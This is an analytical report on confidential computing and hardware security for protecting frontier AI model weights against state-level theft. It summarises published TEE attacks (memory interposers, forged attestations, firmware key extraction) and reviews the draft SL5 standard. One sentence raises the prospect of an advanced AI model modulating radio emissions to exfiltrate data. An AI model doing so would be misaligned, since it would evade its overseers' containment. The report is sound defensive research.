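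This probably still holds. Google Cloud's release notes for June 2026 list a new confidential machine type that uses an Nvidia GPU as its accelerator. For a developer such as Anthropic, which runs Claude on TPUs, Google's private platform is no substitute for a chip whose attestation the developer can check itself.

Jang marks down TPUs and Trainium because she found no evidence that either encrypts memory on the chip, but Nvidia's H100 doesn't do so either. A more useful test is whether the accelerator isolates the weights and proves it to an outside developer. Neither AMD's MI300 nor Amazon's Trainium has been shown to do this on the chip itself, so Gekker and colleagues' advice to build on them looks optimistic.

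OpenAI designed its Jalapeño chip with the chip company Broadcom, so it could have built in the root of trust it asked for in 2024. The OpenAI (2026) announcement covers speed and power use but not security. The omission matters because OpenAI plans to deploy the chip from the end of 2026 in data centres run by Microsoft and other partners. OpenAI has promised a technical report, but only on performance.

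### Why training is harder

An inference server loads finished weights and can run the same approved program for weeks, whereas in training both the weights and the code keep changing. The keys to encrypted training checkpoints also have to survive a crash. If an inference server fails, the developer can send its users to another copy of the model. In a large training run, the other servers may have to wait while a replacement passes attestation and receives the latest checkpoint.

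Training also requires more traffic between accelerators, because they combine their results at every step. Asad and Grunseid trained a 41-billion-weight model on eight B200s and found that each step took 13 percent longer in confidential mode. A mixture-of-experts model of about the same size took 11 percent longer. When they trained the first model with lower-precision numbers, which normally saves time, the penalty rose to 24 percent because communication took up more of each step. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) also identifies transfers between GPUs as the bottleneck, although its multi-GPU results come from an emulation.

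The performance penalty is probably higher for frontier training, which uses thousands of accelerators in many servers. In an ordinary cluster, a network card can read a GPU's memory directly. Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode blocks this, so data moving between servers has to pass through both servers' CPUs and the slow encrypted channel. They did not measure the effect on performance. Jang says that Hopper can't support confidential training at large scale and that Blackwell is only beginning to.

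The same restriction affects some inference systems. A large service may process prompts on one group of servers and generate answers on another, which requires fast transfers between the two. Inference is therefore easiest to protect when the model fits on one server.

### The costs that benchmarks miss

Engineers lose some of their usual tools in confidential mode because Nvidia disables detailed GPU profiling and precise timers. Some serving software uses those timers to select the fastest version of a kernel, and can select a slower one without them.

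Asad and Grunseid had this kind of trouble in their own study. An early test showed a 16 percent performance loss on a workload where the true loss was 2 percent, because earlier programs had left the GPU in a faulty state, which a reboot fixed. To time individual launches, they had to turn on the GPU's debug mode, which a developer protecting weights should never allow in production.

Confidential computing also makes a service more cumbersome to run. In Google's system, nobody can open a command line on the protected servers, even in an emergency, and logs and crash reports can't leave them unless a rule allows it. Google also publishes a fingerprint of each program before using it and pays for outside audits. Apple keeps a permanent record of all the Google Cloud hardware that runs its private AI service. These systems protect users' data, but a developer protecting its weights from a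 cloud partner might need similar controls.

Audits get expensive if the protected program changes often. Suppose checking a release takes two engineers a week. Weekly releases would keep both busy all year, while four releases a year would take them four weeks. Using several kinds of chip multiplies the work. In Wang and colleagues' survey of accelerator TEEs, 43 of the 51 designs work only with a particular combination of CPU and accelerator.

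This work requires engineers who understand GPU drivers, cryptography and serving software. They could otherwise be tightening control of the KMS or finding stray copies of the weights. OpenAI and Anthropic have not said how many engineers their designs would need, so it is hard to tell how much time would be taken from other security work.

#### Keeping the protected program small

A developer can avoid many of these drawbacks by putting only a small, stable inference program in the TEE, such as Pattern Labs and Anthropic's generic loader or Anthropic's virtual accelerator. Engineers can then debug everything outside the TEE as usual. A program that runs the same calculation every time is well suited to CUDA graphs, so it may be faster as well as easier to audit.

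The fixes behind the lowest overheads are part of large serving programs that change quickly. Asad and Grunseid's tests took only several weeks but used two versions of vLLM. New models may also need new kernels. A developer could keep one audited version and add only the fixes it needs, but it would give up some of the latest speed improvements.

Confidential computing is probably worthwhile for a model that fits on one server of Nvidia GPUs, since it reduces throughput by a few percent and requires a handful of audits a year. On a TPU or Trainium, a small program is just as easy to audit, but the developer still needs Google or Amazon to provide isolation and attestation on the chip.

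## Why is it judged insufficient against state attackers?

Confidential computing is designed to make attacks too expensive to be worthwhile, but a state can afford attacks that a company could not. The Confidential Computing Consortium considers whether an attack is "economically or logically viable", and concedes that the answer may be different for states and some academic institutions.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes the state attacker that a developer would face at SL5, RAND's top security level. The draft standard comes from a task force that wants AI developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It assumes an attacker with 1,000 people, years to work, a $1 billion budget, expertise years ahead of anything public, and access that a government has built up over decades. A $10 million attack might not be viable for a competitor,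 but it would use only 1 percent of this attacker's budget.

Researchers have since broken TEEs with equipment that costs less than a laptop.

### What the threat model covers

The Consortium's threat model includes attacks on the host's software and firmware, the attestation protocol and the cryptography. It also includes "basic" physical attacks, such as reading chilled memory chips, plugging a device into a port, or monitoring the bus that carries data between the processor and its memory. It excludes attacks that require long or invasive access to the hardware, such as probing a chip with an electron microscope. It also excludes tampering with a processor in the factory or while the manufacturer is installing its keys. Replaying old data is not clearly in or out of scope, and only some chip makers protect against it.

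The Confidential Computing Consortium's threat model includes bus monitoring, but Intel and AMD both exclude attacks in which someone places a device between the processor and its memory. A developer who relied on the Consortium's model would therefore expect protection that the chips don't provide.

Other organisations build the same exclusion into their plans. In July 2026, MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the American government, published a draft called *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework*. Its threat model assumes that the silicon is sound, that nobody has stolen the signing keys and that the cloud provider deals with physical attacks. These assumptions are reasonable for many businesses, but an SL5 attacker would try to break each of them.

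### Three cheap attacks on memory

In 2025, two groups of academics published three physical attacks on server processors. Each used an interposer, a small device that sits between a memory module and its slot.

| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Georgia Tech and Purdue | KU Leuven and Birmingham | Georgia Tech, Purdue and the company van Schaik |
| Processors | Intel's third-generation Xeon | Intel's third-generation Xeon; AMD chips with SEV-SNP | Intel's fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6; AMD's Zen 5 |
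| Memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5, the newer type |
| Equipment cost | Up to $1,000 | About $50 | Under $1,000 |
| What they obtained | Plaintext matched to encrypted SGX memory | Plaintext from SGX, Intel's provisioning key, and forged AMD attestations | Intel's attestation key, and signing keys from inside an AMD virtual machine |

The costs for the two DDR4 attacks come from Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025), which gives a range of $50 to $1,000 for the pair, and from the Battering RAM team's statement, quoted by The Hacker News (2025). The team's interposer behaves normally while the server starts and passes its checks. The researchers then switch it on to redirect protected memory addresses to places they control. De Meulemeester, Van Bulck and Oswald (2026) report that this let them read and write plaintext in Intel's SGX and plant lasting back doors in AMD's protected virtual machines,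 even with AMD's latest firmware defences installed.

WireTap and TEE.fail only read memory. They exploit the way these processors encrypt it. The same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, as long as the key stays the same. An observer who can't decrypt the data can still recognise repeated values and gradually build a dictionary matching ciphertext to plaintext. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) identifies this form of encryption as a root cause of the Battering RAM attack too.

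Chip makers accepted this weakness to protect more memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that doing so helped raise the limit on protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. The earlier version of SGX for personal computers varied the encryption with every write and resisted this kind of attack, but Intel has discontinued it.

Earlier researchers estimated that a memory interposer would cost around $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand equipment, using tweezers and a simple soldering iron, so money is no longer much of an obstacle. The attacker still has to open the server and, for TEE.fail, control its operating system. A cloud company acting on orders could do both, and so could a government that hosts a model in its own building.

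Attacks that use an interposer on the CPU's memory endanger a frontier model mainly by exposing keys, because they don't read the weights in a GPU's memory.

#### How the manufacturers replied

Intel said in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the research did not change its position that such attacks are out of scope. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it did not plan to provide mitigations because it also considers the attacks out of scope.

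Intel recommends a memory-integrity mode, available on its fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors, as extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. The mode helps when an attacker tampers with memory, but it doesn't stop TEE.fail, which only observes memory. Intel told the TEE.fail researchers that no microcode update (a change to the processor's built-in instructions) could fix the encryption engine, so the researchers expect the attack to remain possible for the foreseeable future. A lasting fix would require new hardware.

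### Why a stolen key is worse than an opened server

An attacker with a stolen attestation key may not need to go near any of the developer's machines. Opening a server that runs a frontier model requires getting past the guards and exposes only what that server holds.

A state attacker can bypass the physical security at the developer's data centres by buying a server with the same kind of processor and extracting its attestation key in their own laboratory. The attacker can then use that key to sign a false report that an ordinary computer is a TEE running the approved loader. If the key management service accepts any genuine chip, it will find a valid signature and the expected measurement, and it will send the data key. An attacker who also has a copy of the encrypted weights can then decrypt them.

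This problem is older than the 2025 attacks. Robert Buhren and colleagues showed in *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (2021) that attackers could extract keys from an AMD processor they had bought and use them against virtual machines on other people's servers. Their work covered AMD processors up to the Zen 3 generation.

TEE.fail showed that newer chips have the same problem. Chuang and colleagues took a key from an Intel machine whose official status was fully up to date, so requiring the latest updates would not have protected a KMS. The key let them sign any report they liked for both SGX and TDX.

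They also passed Nvidia's attestation without stealing a key from a GPU. They presented a genuine attestation from a GPU in a different computer as their own, and ran a chatbot's software with no TEE. This worked because the CPU's TEE is supposed to confirm which GPU is attached to it, and they had forged the CPU's report. Thiergart and colleagues point to a similar dependence in Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, whose memory isolation and code verification rely on the CPU's TEE.

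The researchers demonstrated this on dstack, a publicly available toolkit, not on a frontier developer's KMS. A thief would also need the encrypted weights and a way to contact the KMS, which might accept connections only from certain networks. These obstacles are useful, but they are ordinary security measures, and the developer adopted a TEE in case such measures failed.

### Accepting only listed chips

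The developer can configure the KMS to accept only particular chips instead of every genuine one, much as OpenAI proposed in 2024. Each server processor has a unique identifier, which the verifier can find in the attestation or the manufacturer's certificates. In Sakurai's design, the organisation that manages a group of servers signs a certificate for each identifier, and the verifier checks the identifier against that certificate. A thief's own server has a different identifier, and a stolen key doesn't help him because the manufacturer's certificate ties the key to the chip it came from.

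Several schemes offer versions of this. Sakurai, who works for a Japanese company with a confidential computing laboratory, compares his with four others that address physical attacks:

- AMD can issue cloud companies a signing key that identifies them. The scheme works only on AMD's processors, and seems to be closed to other organisations.
- Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements let any owner vouch for its machines, but only those with Intel's processors.
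- Data Center Execution Assurance links the TEE to a Trusted Platform Module that the cloud company has certified. The extra chip brings its own vulnerabilities.
- The Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a shared register of chips and their locations. Members may have to inspect a machine in person or attach tamper-evident radio tags, and a majority has to approve each addition.

Sakurai's check takes about 5 milliseconds, while a Trusted Platform Module takes 300 to 550. The difference hardly matters for weights, since the KMS checks a loader only when the loader starts. Who maintains the list matters more, because if the cloud company vouches for its own machines, the list protects the developer against outsiders but not against the cloud company.

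A list also leaves the listed machines exposed. Sakurai's threat model excludes attackers who gain physical access to them through poor management or supply-chain tampering. If a technician extracts the key from one listed chip, reports forged with it will carry a listed identifier, and someone in another country can use them until the owner removes that chip from the list. The owner can do this faster than the manufacturer could, but only after learning of the theft. With thousands of chips on the list, the thief can choose the least protected one.

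Listing chips is still a large improvement, because the thief has to reach a guarded machine instead of working undisturbed on one he owns. That would stop most criminals, but a state can recruit a technician with access to the machine.

### Side channels

The Consortium acknowledges that a TEE keeps data secret only if no exploitable side channel reveals it. In its example, a cryptographic calculation performs one step for each 0 in a secret key and two for each 1, so someone who measures the processor's power use can read the key from the pattern. The programmer can hide the pattern by adding a dummy step for each 0, but every side channel needs its own remedy. The Consortium holds chip makers, software suppliers and application developers jointly responsible for finding these remedies.

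Side channels are usually slow, which protects the weights better than it protects the keys. Suppose one leaks 1,000 bits a second. A terabyte of weights would take

8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 1,000 bits per second ≈ 250 years,

while a 32-byte data key would take about a quarter of a second. An attacker would therefore go for the key and take the encrypted weights from storage.

Researchers have also used side channels to take weights directly. A timeline by Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted a model's weights by observing encrypted memory. The calculation suggests this would be a much worse way to steal terabytes of weights.

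AMD has since added features that hide encrypted memory and performance counters from the host. These block some software attacks, but they don't stop someone with an interposer. In the TEE.fail study, researchers recovered signing keys from a protected AMD virtual machine even though its cryptographic library, OpenSSL, used code that takes the same time whatever the key. Such code is the standard defense against timing leaks, but it doesn't hide the encrypted memory traffic that the researchers were reading.

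MITRE treats undiscovered side channels as a remaining risk of sharing a chip with other customers. A developer can reduce that risk by renting whole servers, which keeps other customers off the processor but does not protect against the host.

### Flaws in the firmware

Firmware flaws can let an attacker into a TEE without physical access to the machine. Manufacturers can often patch these flaws, and attestation makes the patch more useful because a KMS can withhold keys from any server that hasn't installed it.

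Google and AMD's handling of a flaw in AMD's microcode shows how vulnerabilities should be fixed and disclosed. The flaw could have let an attacker with administrator rights load malicious microcode. According to Tom's Hardware's *AMD patches a critical microcode vulnerability* (2025), Google reported it on 25 September 2024, AMD fixed it on 17 December, and the two companies made it public on 3 February 2025. AMD says that after the update, a protected virtual machine can confirm from its attestation report that the fix is in place.

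#### A secret that updates can't replace

AMD's method depends on a root secret in each processor. The processor combines this secret with its firmware version to produce a signing key, so a chip running old firmware can't produce the key for a newer version. If an attacker breaks the old firmware, the developer can refuse reports signed with the old key.

In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (May 2026), Shen and Qin used software alone to extract the root secret from Milan, the first generation of AMD's EPYC processors to support SEV-SNP. An attacker who has this secret can calculate the signing key for every firmware version, including versions that AMD has not yet released, and can then forge an attestation report that appears to come from a fully updated server.

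AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* describes the first step as a "legacy attack" that AMD mitigated in 2021 and that is impossible on modern firmware. AMD also told the researchers that an internal expert saw no need to act on the second step because it depends on the first.

This reply doesn't address the main problem, which is that whoever controls the host can put the old firmware back. A TEE is supposed to keep out exactly that attacker. Once the attacker has extracted the root secret, he can sign reports that list the firmware as current. Shen and Qin also point out that AMD can't change the flawed start-up code in chips it has already made.

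Accepting only listed chips would not stop this attack if the administrator of a listed Milan server carried it out. The safest option for the developer is to refuse all Milan processors. Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack on one model of Milan processor and do not claim that it works on later generations.

#### Flaws that nobody has announced

Developers can't refuse a vulnerable version if they don't know about the vulnerability. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists fixes for its server processors dated from 10 November 2025 to January 2026. *AMD Safety Vulnerabilities* (2026), by the German server manufacturer Thomas-Krenn, dates AMD's public bulletins to 11 August 2026. Delaying the announcement gives customers time to update, but an attacker can work out what changed by comparing the old and new firmware.

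Other recent flaws suggest that more remain undiscovered. In February, AMD (2026) announced several that its own and outside audits had found. One could let a privileged attacker switch on a debugging interface inside the chip. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists fixes from late 2025 for Fabricked, an attack that bypasses SEV-SNP by misdirecting data inside the processor as it starts up.

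These examples mostly concern AMD, partly because outsiders have studied its security processor for years and AMD has published some of its firmware. The examples don't show that Intel's or Nvidia's firmware is safer. A state may also know of flaws that nobody has reported, and RAND's research on undiscovered vulnerabilities suggests years could pass before anyone else found them.

### Tampering and pressure on the chip maker

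A state could tamper with the hardware before the developer receives it. The Confidential Computing Consortium's threat model covers "gross" changes to a server, such as an added debugging port, but not an attack on the processor during manufacture.

The thief could intercept a new server on its way to the data centre, extract its attestation key and send it on, perhaps without altering the processor. An inspection would find nothing out of place, and the developer would add the chip to its list of trusted machines while the thief kept a working copy of the key.

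Sakurai suggests resetting the server's identity when it arrives, which could make a key taken in transit useless. Intel's SGX allows this, but he leaves resettable identifiers for other systems to future work. A reset would not remove a back door in the silicon. Thiergart and colleagues require inspections, checks for counterfeits and, where possible, several suppliers. These measures make tampering harder, but comparing chips would not reveal a back door in their design, because every chip would have it.

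The chip maker could also break the system. Sakurai notes that the manufacturer knows each chip's attestation key or the secret from which the chip derives it. An employee working for a foreign intelligence service might be able to steal those secrets without opening a server. Someone with access to the company's signing systems might approve malicious firmware or certify a key that belongs to no real chip.

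MITRE considers one version of this threat, in which a cloud company or chip maker is pressured into having its attestation service approve a false machine. MITRE proposes that the verifier check the chip's signature directly instead of relying on the service. The verifier would still have to trust the manufacturer, because MITRE assumes that the chip and its signing keys are sound.

The American government could order Intel, AMD or Nvidia to cooperate, but developers and customers in other countries have more reason to worry about this, because the government could also pressure an American developer directly for its weights. For an American developer, the greater danger is probably a foreign spy inside one of the chip makers, and no public evidence shows how well these companies protect their most important keys against spies.

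### Will AI make these flaws easier to find or fix?

AI systems with strong hacking skills could help both attackers and defenders. There is little direct evidence about how well they find flaws in a TEE, and the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face attacked ordinary computer systems rather than TEEs. The best guide is therefore how people have found and repaired known flaws.

Much of the work is slow analysis of undocumented code, which AI could make cheaper. AMD's 2021 bulletin disclosing the first Milan flaw gave no technical details. Shen and Qin had to study the firmware to find the cause, and they reported a working attack to AMD more than four years after the bulletin. An AI system that could do the same analysis in days would help attackers find the flaws behind vague security bulletins. Attackers would also need fewer of the rare specialists who currently make a state operation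 so expensive.

AI could also help manufacturers write repairs faster, but writing the repair is only part of the delay. In the Google case, AMD took 12 weeks to fix the flaw, and customers had another seven to install the update before the announcement. Faster programming won't much shorten the time server makers need to adapt new firmware to their products, or the time operators need to restart their machines.

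Some flaws are built into the hardware and can't be fixed with an update, including those in Milan's start-up code and in the encryption engine exploited in the 2025 attacks. For such flaws, AI is likely to help attackers more than defenders until the developer replaces the chips.

Defenders could be better placed with chips that don't exist yet, because a manufacturer can search its designs for flaws before production and has plans that outsiders don't. If AI makes that search easy, future chips may have fewer flaws than today's. However, a foreign agency that had stolen the plans could run the same search, and it would need to find only one flaw that the manufacturer had missed.

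AI helps attackers less in gaining physical access. It could help an agency identify a vulnerable technician or plan a visit, but someone still has to open the server.

### Is a breakable protection worth having?

The sceptics mostly argue that confidential computing can't be the main defence against a state. ANSSI judges it "not sufficient on its own" to secure a whole system, and advises organisations to adopt it only where the expected benefit exceeds the development cost. Chuang and colleagues tell users they still have to trust their cloud provider. Thiergart and colleagues list gaps in current accelerators and note that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks.

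Defenders of confidential computing don't claim that it is unbreakable. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026), whose lead editor is Dan Middleton of Nvidia, presents the technology as a set of capabilities whose benefits grow as an organisation builds them into more of its systems. Nvidia sells the hardware, so its support is unsurprising. The security expert Bruce Schneier, who is more independent, calls enclaves "critical" to cloud computing in Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) and adds that "of course, they have vulnerabilities".

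Thiergart and colleagues belong in both groups. They want accelerators that protect the weights even if an attacker takes over the host or physically attacks the chip, but they don't rely on those accelerators alone. They would also keep the weights in Weight Enclaves, isolated network zones that each occupy a single building. A physical limit on outgoing data is supposed to prevent theft even if every other measure fails.

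Without a TEE, a spy with a stolen administrator's login might copy the weights from another country. He could try the same method on several developers at once, and if he were caught, his government could deny involvement. With a well-configured TEE on the same system, he needs an unknown flaw, a forged attestation or an accomplice in the building. A state can obtain any of these, but not for every target it might want to attack.

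The added risk of detection depends on the method. Fitting an interposer means taking a server offline and opening it, which leaves a gap in the server's records. According to an account quoted on Schneier's blog, the TEE.fail attack takes three minutes, so in a large data centre it could pass for routine maintenance. Extracting a key from a server the thief has bought carries almost no risk of detection, unless the KMS accepts only listed chips. Using an unknown software flaw risks revealing it, so an agency may prefer to save it for a more important target, though the weights of a frontier model could well be that target.

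The TEE also reduces the number of attackers who can succeed, but this benefit fades as a chip ages. The cost of a memory interposer has fallen from about $170,000 to less than $1,000, and Shen and Qin have published the code for their attack. A few years after a technique required a state's specialists, a competent student with access to the right server may be able to use it. A developer that keeps old chips in service will gradually lose protection against non-state attackers too.

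Delaying an attack also has some value. If a TEE adds a year to a state's operation, the stolen model may no longer be the best available, though it could still be dangerous.

A TEE can therefore be worth having even if a state can break it, provided nothing else changes. But a developer that trusts its TEEs may put the weights in more places, including some it would otherwise consider too risky. If the TEE halves the chance of theft at each site but the developer uses three times as many sites, the total risk rises by roughly half.

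## What would hardware need to withstand a state?

To withstand a state, an accelerator would have to protect the weights by itself, even from an attacker who controls the server around it or has physical possession of the chip. Thiergart and colleagues ask for roughly this in the draft SL5 standard and report that commercial chips still fall short.

### Who wrote the draft standard

The six authors belong to the SL5 Task Force, a project founded in March 2025 at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit. They consulted about 100 engineers and security specialists. The people they thank include OpenAI's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton of Anthropic and a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency (NSA). Two others they thank work for Irregular, so this document is not fully independent of the earlier proposals either. The draft mentions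 chip providers among the advisers, but its contributor list, which was not final, names nobody from Nvidia, AMD or Intel.

Version 0.1 came out in March 2026, and Thiergart and colleagues updated a web copy on 4 June without changing the version number. The updated copy has 43 security controls, which add to NIST SP 800-53, a widely used American catalogue of security measures. They cover only what takes years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and trained staff. By contrast, RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 controls that a developer could put in place within six to 12 months.

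The Task Force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. That is possible only if suitable buildings and chips already exist, so the draft covers them first.

Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a developer close to automating its own AI research, which they expect to gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. Their draft therefore puts the model on a network with no outside connections, where it could not serve customers over the internet. The developer chooses which models need this protection, so it could keep selling access to less capable ones.

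### What the accelerator must do

Each accelerator needs its own identity, based on a secret key that the manufacturer embeds in the chip, and a key store that the host cannot read. It uses both to sign a record of the firmware it started with. This prevents a thief from passing off an emulated accelerator as a real one. Accelerators must also authenticate each other without relying on the host.

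An embedded identity like this could have blocked the attack in the TEE.fail study, in which researchers passed off the attestation of a GPU in another computer as their own. If the key management service (KMS) encrypts the data key for the GPU itself, the computer that used the other GPU's attestation can't decrypt it. The identity is "unforgeable", as Thiergart and colleagues call it, only while its secret stays in the chip, and researchers have extracted similar secrets from Intel and AMD processors.

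The accelerator must also control access to its own memory. A host normally reads that memory through direct memory access, a fast way of copying data between devices. Under the draft, the accelerator restricts which areas the host can reach, and even the host's most privileged software cannot override it. The accelerator must block the host's access before decrypting anything, and encrypt the results before restoring access.

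Links between accelerators need encryption because an attacker could tap them and collect weights or intermediate results. This is in addition to the encryption between the developer and the accelerator, which keeps the data from the host.

The draft also requires tamper protection wherever the chip holds plaintext, including the compute cores and the accelerator's memory. A chip might, for example, detect that someone is opening it and erase its contents. Thiergart and colleagues let each organisation choose the mechanism and don't specify how long a chip should resist a well-equipped laboratory. This requirement is their vaguest and probably the hardest to meet, since a state can buy the same chips and practise on them.

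Finally, the accelerator must run only signed code. It must reject firmware that the manufacturer has not signed, whatever privileges the host has, because altered firmware could switch off all the other protections. Each of the small programs that make up a training or inference job must also be signed, or a host could replace one with a program that copies the weights.

Developers would have to write these demands into their contracts before the manufacturer finishes designing the chip. They would then test a sample of the delivered chips to check that the host can't read protected memory, that attestations are valid and that the chips reject unsigned code. These tests could reveal a protection that doesn't work, but a chip with a well-hidden back door would probably pass.

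### How current chips fall short

Thiergart and colleagues find that Nvidia's Blackwell falls short because it relies on the CPU's TEE for memory isolation and code verification. Commercial threat models also exclude physical attacks, so no manufacturer promises the tamper protection that SL5 needs.

*GUARDAIN*, by Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, notes that confidential computing on Nvidia's previous generation, Hopper, needs a confidential virtual machine on the host and a trusted driver. Most of the team work for Huawei, which makes competing chips. *Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator*, by Vaswani, Volos and colleagues (2023), similarly says that Hopper's TEE works together with one on the CPU. Most of that team worked for Microsoft, which buys Nvidia's GPUs.

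The draft's assessment relies on Nvidia documents from 2023 and August 2025 and doesn't cover Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. Press coverage of Rubin describes encryption across a whole rack of chips, but that would meet only the requirement for encrypted links.

### When approved steps add up to a theft

A host can run approved programs in a harmful order even if every program is signed. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and write that current chips have no mechanism to prevent it.

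Suppose an accelerator accepts one signed program that adds two lists of numbers and another that copies a list to the output. Ordinary inference needs both. But an attacker who controls the host could add a list of zeros to the weights and copy the result to the output, extracting the weights without running any unapproved code. If the accelerator encrypts its output for the customer, the attacker also needs a customer account, which may be easy to open.

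A developer can't review every possible order. With 100 approved programs, a sequence of only ten steps could take

100¹⁰ = 10²⁰ different forms.

#### Checking the order

One remedy is to have the accelerator's firmware check that the programs run in an approved order. GuardAIn, the design by Dhar and colleagues, does this with message authentication codes, short tags that only someone with the right secret key can produce:

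1. The model's owner encrypts the weights and the programs, then makes a tag for the whole series of programs in the right order.
2. The host copies the encrypted files to the accelerator and fills a queue with tasks, each of which points to the place in memory where its program starts.
3. The customer's software, which has received the owner's tag, makes one tag for the list of places and another for the series.
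4. When the host gives the command to run the model, the accelerator cuts off the host's access to its memory and to the queue.
5. The accelerator checks the queue against the customer's tag for the list and stops if they don't match.
6. It decrypts the programs and checks their order against the remaining tag. If that matches too, it decrypts the weights.

The host can't change the queue after the check because it has already lost access. The host still learns the model's architecture, which its software needs to arrange the work.

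This protects the weights only if the approved order is safe. Dhar and colleagues exclude bugs in the owner's programs from their threat model, so the developer would still have to audit those programs.

#### Giving the host less to arrange

The other remedy is to merge many small operations into a few large programs, called fused kernels, and verify that none of them leaks data, alone or in combination with the others. If a single program takes a prompt and returns only the model's answer, the host has no intermediate steps to rearrange.

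Thiergart and colleagues point out that a developer could do this without the chip maker's help, so it might be ready sooner. However, it requires larger, more complicated software, which is harder to write and verify, and a new model or chip may need a new version.

The draft leaves open whether either remedy is practical for all the work a developer does with weights. Inference repeats the same steps, so it should be the easiest case, while interpretability is probably the hardest. The draft also bans interactive programming on the systems that hold the weights, so every new experiment there would need testing and a signature first.

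### Designs that leave out the CPU

Thiergart and colleagues cite Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design for Huawei's Ascend chips, as evidence that an accelerator can protect data without trusting the CPU. Aritra Dhar is the lead author of both Ascend-CC and GuardAIn, which let the accelerator isolate its own memory and check the order of tasks. An American developer worried about foreign states is unlikely to buy Huawei's chips, but Dhar and colleagues argue that much of their design would work on other accelerators that split jobs into tasks in the same way.

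#### GuardAIn

Dhar and colleagues built GuardAIn on an existing chip, the Ascend 910A, by changing its firmware and software, which took about 2,000 lines of added code and no new hardware. In inference tests, the slowdown was generally below 0.1 percent for Llama models with 7 to 13 billion weights. GPT-Neo, with only 125 million weights, slowed by 16 percent with a 50-token prompt and 0.9 percent with a 2,000-token prompt. Longer prompts reduce the percentage slowdown because the model's calculation time grows faster than the encryption time.

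Loading a model takes longer because the chip has to decrypt all the weights. Loading GPT-Neo took an extra 0.17 seconds, an increase of 50 to 71 percent, but the model is loaded only once per session. Training a language model with 162 million weights took 0.16 percent longer.

These figures come from a single chip handling one request at a time, so they are weak evidence of how a frontier model spread over many chips would perform. The links between Ascend 910A chips carry 60 gigabytes (480 gigabits) a second. GuardAIn's encryption, which runs on the chip's general-purpose cores, reached at most 6.1 gigabytes a second, about a tenth of that. Dhar and colleagues conclude that protecting a model split across several chips would need dedicated encryption hardware.

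The GuardAIn paper also claims that a cloud provider with physical access can't compromise the device, because all data entering and leaving it is encrypted. This protects well against someone who taps the connection to the host. But GuardAIn decrypts the weights in the accelerator's memory, so a state that probed that memory could read them. Its threat model also excludes side channels.

#### Graphcore's ITX

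Vaswani and colleagues, mainly from Microsoft and the British chip company Graphcore, built ITX's protections into the hardware of Graphcore's GC200 accelerator, whose design went to the factory in 2020. The additions take up less than 1 percent of the chip, and the encryption engines run at the full speed of the connection to the host. ITX slowed standard neural-network training jobs by less than 5 percent.

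The GC200 keeps its working data in about 900 megabytes of memory spread among its cores. Code and data are in plaintext only inside the chip, so an attacker can't read them by tapping separate memory chips. But frontier models are far larger than 900 megabytes. Holding a terabyte of weights would take more than 1,100 such chips, unless they kept fetching encrypted weights from outside. More chips would also need more links between them, and the prototype doesn't encrypt those links.

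ITX makes composition attacks harder because the compiler fixes every calculation and data transfer before the job starts. On a GPU, the host's software directs the work while the job runs. Dhar and colleagues object that Graphcore's approach rules out interactive AI software and requires extensive hardware changes. The first objection matters more to researchers than to a service that runs the same model all day. The second seems overstated, given how little of the chip ITX uses.

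The prototype's root of trust is on a separate chip on the same board as the accelerator, and an attacker could tap the connection between the two. Vaswani and colleagues expect later versions to move the root of trust onto the accelerator and encrypt the links. But they assume that nobody can extract secrets from inside the chip, and their threat model mostly excludes physical probes and power measurements.

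The table compares Blackwell and the two prototypes with the draft's requirements. The Blackwell entries combine Nvidia's description of its keys and links with the shortfalls that Thiergart and colleagues report.

| SL5 demand | Nvidia Blackwell | GuardAIn | ITX prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in identity and key storage | Signing key fused into the chip | Yes, in the accelerator's security module | On a separate chip on the board |
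| Memory isolation that the accelerator controls | Depends on the CPU's TEE | Yes | Yes |
| Encrypted links between chips | Yes, for up to eight GPUs | No, one chip only | No |
| Tamper protection wherever data is in plaintext | Physical attacks out of scope | None described for the memory | Relies on the chip's package |
| Signed code only | Verification depends on the CPU's TEE | Yes | Attestation identifies the program |
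| Defence against composition attacks | None | Checks the order of tasks | The compiler fixes the order |

The prototypes are fairly good evidence that the CPU can be removed from the trusted computing base without much loss of speed. Neither team tried to show that a chip can resist attack by a state's laboratory, so the prototypes provide no evidence of that.

### What the building has to do

Thiergart and colleagues would put the accelerator servers, and everyone who works with them, in "Red Zones" built to the standards American intelligence agencies use for rooms that hold highly classified information. The walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken barrier, normally without windows. Visitors enter through a pair of interlocking doors, which stop one person from following another in, and no wireless devices are allowed.

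Some of these measures cover attacks that the chips don't protect against. GuardAIn and ITX, for example, don't protect against someone who infers secrets from power use. In a Red Zone, separate power conditioning would hide variations in power use from anyone measuring the supply outside, and metal shielding would block radio signals. The racks that hold the weights need their own shielding, which reduces signal power by 100 decibels, or a factor of ten billion. The draft also raises the risk that an advanced AI model could deliberately vary a machine's radio emissions to send out information.

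This shielding does not stop someone who is already inside with a probe. The government standard requires guards to respond to an alarm within five minutes where protected material is not locked away, but the TEE.fail attack reportedly takes three minutes. The site's security therefore depends heavily on controlling who may enter.

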